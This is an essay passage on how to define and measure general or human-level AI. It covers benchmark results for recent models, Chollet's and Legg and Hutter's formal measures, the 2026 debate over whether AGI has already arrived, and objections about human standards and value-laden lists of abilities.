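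**Vision.** According to OpenAI, the models received each frame of the ARC-AGI-3 games as text, so their results don't show that they can see well. On *Humanity's First Exam*, visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text. That fits Khoja and Hiscott's diagnosis of the models of 2025. Models have certainly improved at reading a computer screen, since Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. But when the best models fail at things people find easy, the failure is still most often in perception.

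**Hearing.** GPT-5 scored zero on telling speech sounds apart, rhythm, musical judgment and holding sounds in working memory. The AGI Society's summary of areas where Astra has been tested includes software, science and professional work, but not hearing. Nothing in the September claims concerns these abilities.

**Hallucinations.** GPT-5 hallucinated far too often to get any points. Higher scores on difficult exams don't show whether this has changed. Using tools, Astra got 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but that score doesn't separate hallucinations (confident false answers) from admissions that it didn't know. In their research on metacognition, Petrova and colleagues found that very accurate models routinely approved their own errors, which is a reason for caution.

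OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averages about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a higher score. This is useful progress on long tasks, but it may not carry over to the speed tests that GPT-5 failed. Those tests use very short tasks, and a model could halve its time on a long task by planning better without reacting any faster.

**Lasting memory** was GPT-5's most serious failure, and newer systems deal with it mainly by writing things down. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that explores a game in short bursts of actions and saves the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any programs it can reuse. It can still use these files after its context window fills up and it starts a new one. Nothing about the test games enters the model's weights, yet the agent scored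 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using an open model on a single graphics card.

Notes can carry knowledge through a task that is too long for the context window, but they can also lose a lot of it. Astra kept its notes in a compact shorthand, recording details such as which part of a machine to extend and which to retract, and ARC Prize praised their precision. But when Astra relied mainly on these notes to recall its earlier thinking, it scored 37 points lower than when the adapter preserved the reasoning itself. Some of that difference comes from how the two harnesses handle long conversations. The rest suggests that even a very capable model is not yet good at deciding what it will need to remember.

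The memory tests in the ten-domain definition are harder in one respect for a system that relies on notes, because it can't tell in advance what to save. When an agent plays a game, the rules are clearly worth saving. In the memory tests, the question comes after days' worth of unrelated experiences and might be about the plot of a film, the layout of a design or what someone said in passing. A system could save every word and search the record later, which would make it better than any person at recalling a phone number. Saving what a film looked like would be harder, and storing a record of practice is not the same as becoming more skilled. Epoch AI's results with the game Earthborne Rangers suggest that turning practice into skill remains a problem.

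Burnell and colleagues note that many current systems learn only during training or within a context window, and think a robust system should be able to keep learning and retain what it learns. Whether saved notes are enough still depends on the definition and the grader. A better test would have people and AI systems practice an unfamiliar skill for several days, with notes allowed for both, and then try a new version of the task a week later. A system that improved as much as the people did would have the kind of memory that GPT-5 lacked, wherever it was stored.

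## Should general intelligence be defined by a list at all?

If current systems are bad at turning practice into lasting skill, a definition could test only that ability instead of a whole list. Some researchers already define intelligence as the ability to learn or adapt, and see the abilities on a list as results of it. Others object that no person has every ability on the list, that human ability is an arbitrary standard, or that whoever writes the list builds in their own values.

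### Intelligence as learning

A set of tests can mislead if a developer has prepared a system for them. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter imagine a computer with separate programs for completing number sequences, finding patterns in shapes and solving verbal analogies. It might get a respectable IQ score but be nearly useless at anything else. A test of knowledge can also underrate someone who learns quickly but had little schooling.

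François Chollet, the creator of ARC-AGI, built a definition around learning in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. Developers can "buy" skill at a known task with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data, so his formula takes both into account. In outline:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

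- *Value* is how much the examiner cares about the task, and *skill* is how well the system does it after training.
- *Generalization difficulty* is how much the behavior needed in the test differs from the simplest behavior that would have worked in training.
- *Priors* are the useful information the system had before training.
- *Experience* is the useful new information it received during training.

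Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task of the same difficulty. Both have priors of 0.2, but the first needs experience of 0.3 and the second needs 0.8. The first system scores twice as high on this task, because its result is divided by priors plus experience, which is 0.5 for the first system and 1 for the second.

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. In training, a system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The shortest rule that fits is to call every positive number "true". The test includes −0.1, which is also "true", so the rule fails. A system that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right.

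The full formula measures difficulty, priors and experience by the length of the shortest computer program that does a given job. Nobody can calculate that length in general, so ARC-AGI applies the same ideas without computing the formula.

### Legg and Hutter's universal measure

Legg and Hutter's own definition is broader. In *Universal Intelligence*, they describe intelligence as an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They deliberately don't list abilities such as reasoning and planning. These matter because they help an agent succeed, and some agents might succeed by using abilities that people lack. Their formula is:

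Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which could be a game, a puzzle or anything else that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The Σ adds up the results over every such environment a computer could simulate.

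Each extra bit in an environment's description halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does well in one fairly complex environment and badly in nearly all the others. A basic program that tracks which action has worked best in each situation would score higher.

This measure avoids choosing domains by including everything, but it still requires choosing a "reference machine", in effect the language programs are written in, which determines how long each program is. Legg and Hutter admit that changing this machine can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, cites a more damaging result, that the right choice of machine can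 make any software agent optimal. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the use of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, to justify the weights.

The score is also impossible to calculate exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating it by testing agents in randomly generated environments. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test was not straightforward.

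### Bennett's artificial scientist

Bennett objects that both formulas treat intelligence as a property of software, although success also depends on the hardware, the body and the surroundings. Bennett defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, so a system that needs less data and energy to adapt counts as more intelligent. Bennett describes an AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist and can plan and carry out useful experiments.

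Under this definition, one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, plus more. Many jagged systems can't be ranked this way. If an AI learns mathematics better than a scientist but can't learn to use a pipette, neither is more adaptable.

Defining general intelligence as an artificial scientist also leads to a list of requirements. Bennett says such a scientist needs autonomy, agency, motives, the ability to learn about cause and effect, and a balance between exploring and using what it already knows. A tester would have to check each of these.

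### Why a test of learning still needs a list

Any test of learning has to give the system something to learn. A person who picks up languages easily may be slow to learn juggling, so a test of how generally someone learns should include both. Chollet accepts that intelligence is tied to a range of tasks, and says that valuing one range over another is "entirely subjective". ARC-AGI also assumes four kinds of knowledge that people seem to be born with, about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

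Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that a checklist of fixed abilities is the wrong approach because someone could always add more skills. They want to measure how fast a system learns new tasks instead. But they count only tasks with "utility" and leave open what that means, so someone still has to choose the tasks.

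A list can include learning as a domain, as Google DeepMind's does, and require a minimum score in it so that high scores in other domains can't make up for a failure to learn.

Learning ability is also only part of what people mean by human-level AI. The online magazine The Hinternet suggests that an AGI need not already know Karakalpak, a language spoken in Uzbekistan, as long as it could learn it. That is reasonable for one language, but a system that could learn anything and had so far learned nothing would be no use in a hospital. The importance of learning is a good reason to require a test of it and to use unfamiliar tasks in every domain, but testers would still need a list of abilities.

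### The claim that AGI has already arrived

A standard of "all domains" may also require more than any person can do. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a comment in *Nature* that people hold AI to a higher standard than they hold one another. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that they reject four requirements for general intelligence: perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of thinking, and superintelligence. They ask instead whether a system has enough breadth and depth, judging this by comparison with clear cases such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

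They sort the evidence into three tiers.

| Tier | What it requires | Do leading language models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Gold-medal olympiad results, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not claimed, and few people meet it |

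Johnson mentions a 2025 study in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. Chen and colleagues conclude that current language models have general intelligence if individual people do.

They also defend models that need far more data than a child does. In a passage a reader quotes in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they say that someone who takes ten years to master chess is as good a player as someone who takes one year. Chollet's definition implies that the slower learner is less intelligent, even if the two play equally well. The right view depends on whether we want to know what a system can do now or how much it would gain from new experience.

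Chen and colleagues also use a list. Their examples of domains, as quoted by Salvaggio (2026) in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, are mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks. These don't include lasting memory or vision. A model that keeps nothing between sessions could do well in all five but would lose at least ten points under the ten-domain definition. People therefore disagree about whether AGI has arrived partly because they use different lists.

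The argument that nobody can do everything is stronger against a list of professions than against a list of basic abilities. Nobody has mastered law, music and engineering, but nearly every adult can remember last week, recognize a friend and plan a meal. The share of people who would pass depends on the threshold. Only 9% of people are above the median in all ten faculties, but with the same bell curves and correlations, about 60% are above the 10th percentile in all ten, and about 93% are above the 1st. A definition meant to include almost every adult would need very low thresholds, but a system with no lasting memory would still fail it.

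### How critics replied

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse Chen and colleagues of confusing benchmark results with general intelligence. They cite a study in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The verdicts often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back while the models gave confident answers. A test that recorded only the verdicts would have missed this difference. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly argues that better benchmark scores don't show that a system meets the requirements for general intelligence, because existing benchmarks don't test all of them.

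Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that AGI originally meant robust and flexible ability in new situations, and that Chen and colleagues redefined it. This part of their reply is weaker. The earliest known definition of AGI, Gubrud's from 1997, was about replacing people in industrial and military work, yet they treat economic definitions as a later redefinition. They also play down AI's mathematical proofs as just recombining existing techniques, which is harder to defend since OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations.

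In the discussion at Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, Daniel Story points out an inconsistency in Chen and colleagues' argument. They first define AGI informally as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but later say that requiring a body shows "an anthropocentric bias". If human abilities set the standard, Chen and colleagues need another reason to leave out abilities that involve movement.

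Other critics object to judging intelligence by performance at all. In the same discussion, Tim Maudlin describes an enormous table that contains a suitable reply to anything a person might type. A program that looked up its replies in this table could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Maudlin argues that we can infer intelligence from a person's answers because we know that other people produce answers in much the same way as we do, whereas we don't know this about a computer.

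In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that statistical text prediction is enough to explain what language models do, so there is no need to suppose that they are intelligent. But if neuroscientists could one day explain all human behavior by the activity of neurons, people would still be intelligent. Saying that a model predicts text also doesn't explain how it solves a particular problem it has never seen before.

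Maudlin's argument is stronger, and it is an objection to any list. If intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers, good performance on every listed ability can't prove that the system is intelligent. But a definition of human-level AI can be about what systems can do. An employer deciding whether to replace a translator with an AI system needs to know how good its translations are, and doesn't need to know whether it understands them.

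Some responses fall between the two sides. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) says that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities", so AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. Duraisamy (2026), in a post that praises the *Nature* comment, says that "jagged" and "operational" general intelligence is here. A profile with a result for each domain would express both views better than a yes or no.

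### Is human ability an arbitrary standard?

"The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told Musser. Goldfeder and colleagues go further and say that people aren't general at all, and only think they are because they can't see their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, would lose to a program that isn't very hard to write.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* gives examples of small changes that make a problem much harder for people. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but bad at finding the longest. They can fit shapes together in two dimensions and, with more trouble, in three, but are effectively unable to do it in four.

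Any intelligence will look uneven on a list made for a different one. Chen and colleagues note that an octopus can control its eight arms independently. If octopuses wrote the list, people would score zero on this ability and have a jagged profile. A list based on language models might include translating between fifty languages and reading a novel in under a minute, and nearly everyone would fail.

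Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied to this argument in December 2025. They say the brain is general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Their answer is more relevant to a definition that has to be tested, because examiners can only measure what people do with the resources they have.

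Mathematics also rules out being good at everything. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, any two problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that researchers should give up both generality and human ability as goals. They propose aiming instead for systems that can learn to outdo people at any human task and to do useful tasks that people can't.

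Chollet uses the same theorem to defend the human standard. Since intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, and the human range is the only one researchers can currently study meaningfully, he considers a human frame of reference "not only legitimate" but necessary.

Chollet's conclusion is better for a definition of human-level AI. People are the only example of general intelligence that nearly everyone accepts, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues and Burnell and colleagues both use them as the reference point. People also do the work that machines might take over. The horse was an arbitrary choice as a unit of power, but early makers of steam engines used horsepower because buyers wanted to know how many horses an engine would replace.

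A measure of intelligence without a human standard can give results that few people would care about. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score very high on their measure, because much of the human brain is specialized for the human senses. If so, a system could outscore every person and still be bad at most of what people do.

The human standard is less useful for predicting which systems will matter. AlphaFold, for instance, is important to biology although it does only one kind of task. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) recommends asking which parts of human competence AI systems copy, scale up or bypass. A list of domains can help answer that question, and its writers could add abilities that people lack. The objection therefore counts against calling a list of human abilities "general", but not against using lists.

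### Who decides what goes on the list?

Anyone who writes a list has to decide what matters. Hendrycks and colleagues give ten points to mathematics and one point to planning, while OpenAI's charter counts only economically valuable work. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that every definition of AGI depends on some group's values. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that the word both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) adds that industry and venture capital favor definitions based on measurable usefulness because these can show a return on investment.

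Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, want researchers to give up AGI as the main goal of their field. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse, including these four:

- People use the same term and wrongly assume that they agree about the goal.
- Researchers present political and ethical choices as purely technical ones.
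- Luck or incentives make a goal popular without good reason. For example, researchers earn money and prestige for top benchmark scores that may not predict how well a system works in practice.
- Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.

The other two are the exclusion of some communities and disciplines from setting goals, and bad science based on vague concepts. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues would replace AGI with several specific goals and involve a wider range of people in choosing them.

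Definitions that don't use lists still depend on value judgments. Chollet's formula includes a term for the value of each task. Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference machine for their measure, universal intelligence, though they say it doesn't depend on subjective criteria. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues cite it as an example of defining intelligence while ignoring the values behind the definition. A list at least makes many of these choices visible. A critic can see that planning is worth one point and argue for five, which is impossible with a phrase like "human-level intelligence".

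AGI could still be a useful goal without an agreed definition. Someone driving from New York to Chicago knows which way to go and doesn't need to decide whether the suburbs count until the end of the trip. The same may be true of AGI. This would explain why people could work toward it for decades without agreeing on a definition, and why they argue about the definition more now.

The comparison works only if everyone is going to roughly the same place. A company that wants AI to do office work and a hospital that wants robots to lift patients may need different research from the start. The exact destination also matters once a contract or a law depends on it. But different contracts and laws can use different lists; a labor ministry might include lifting and carrying, while a safety regulator might care more about deception and long-term planning. The objection about values is a good reason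 not to make either list the official definition of intelligence, but both could still be useful.
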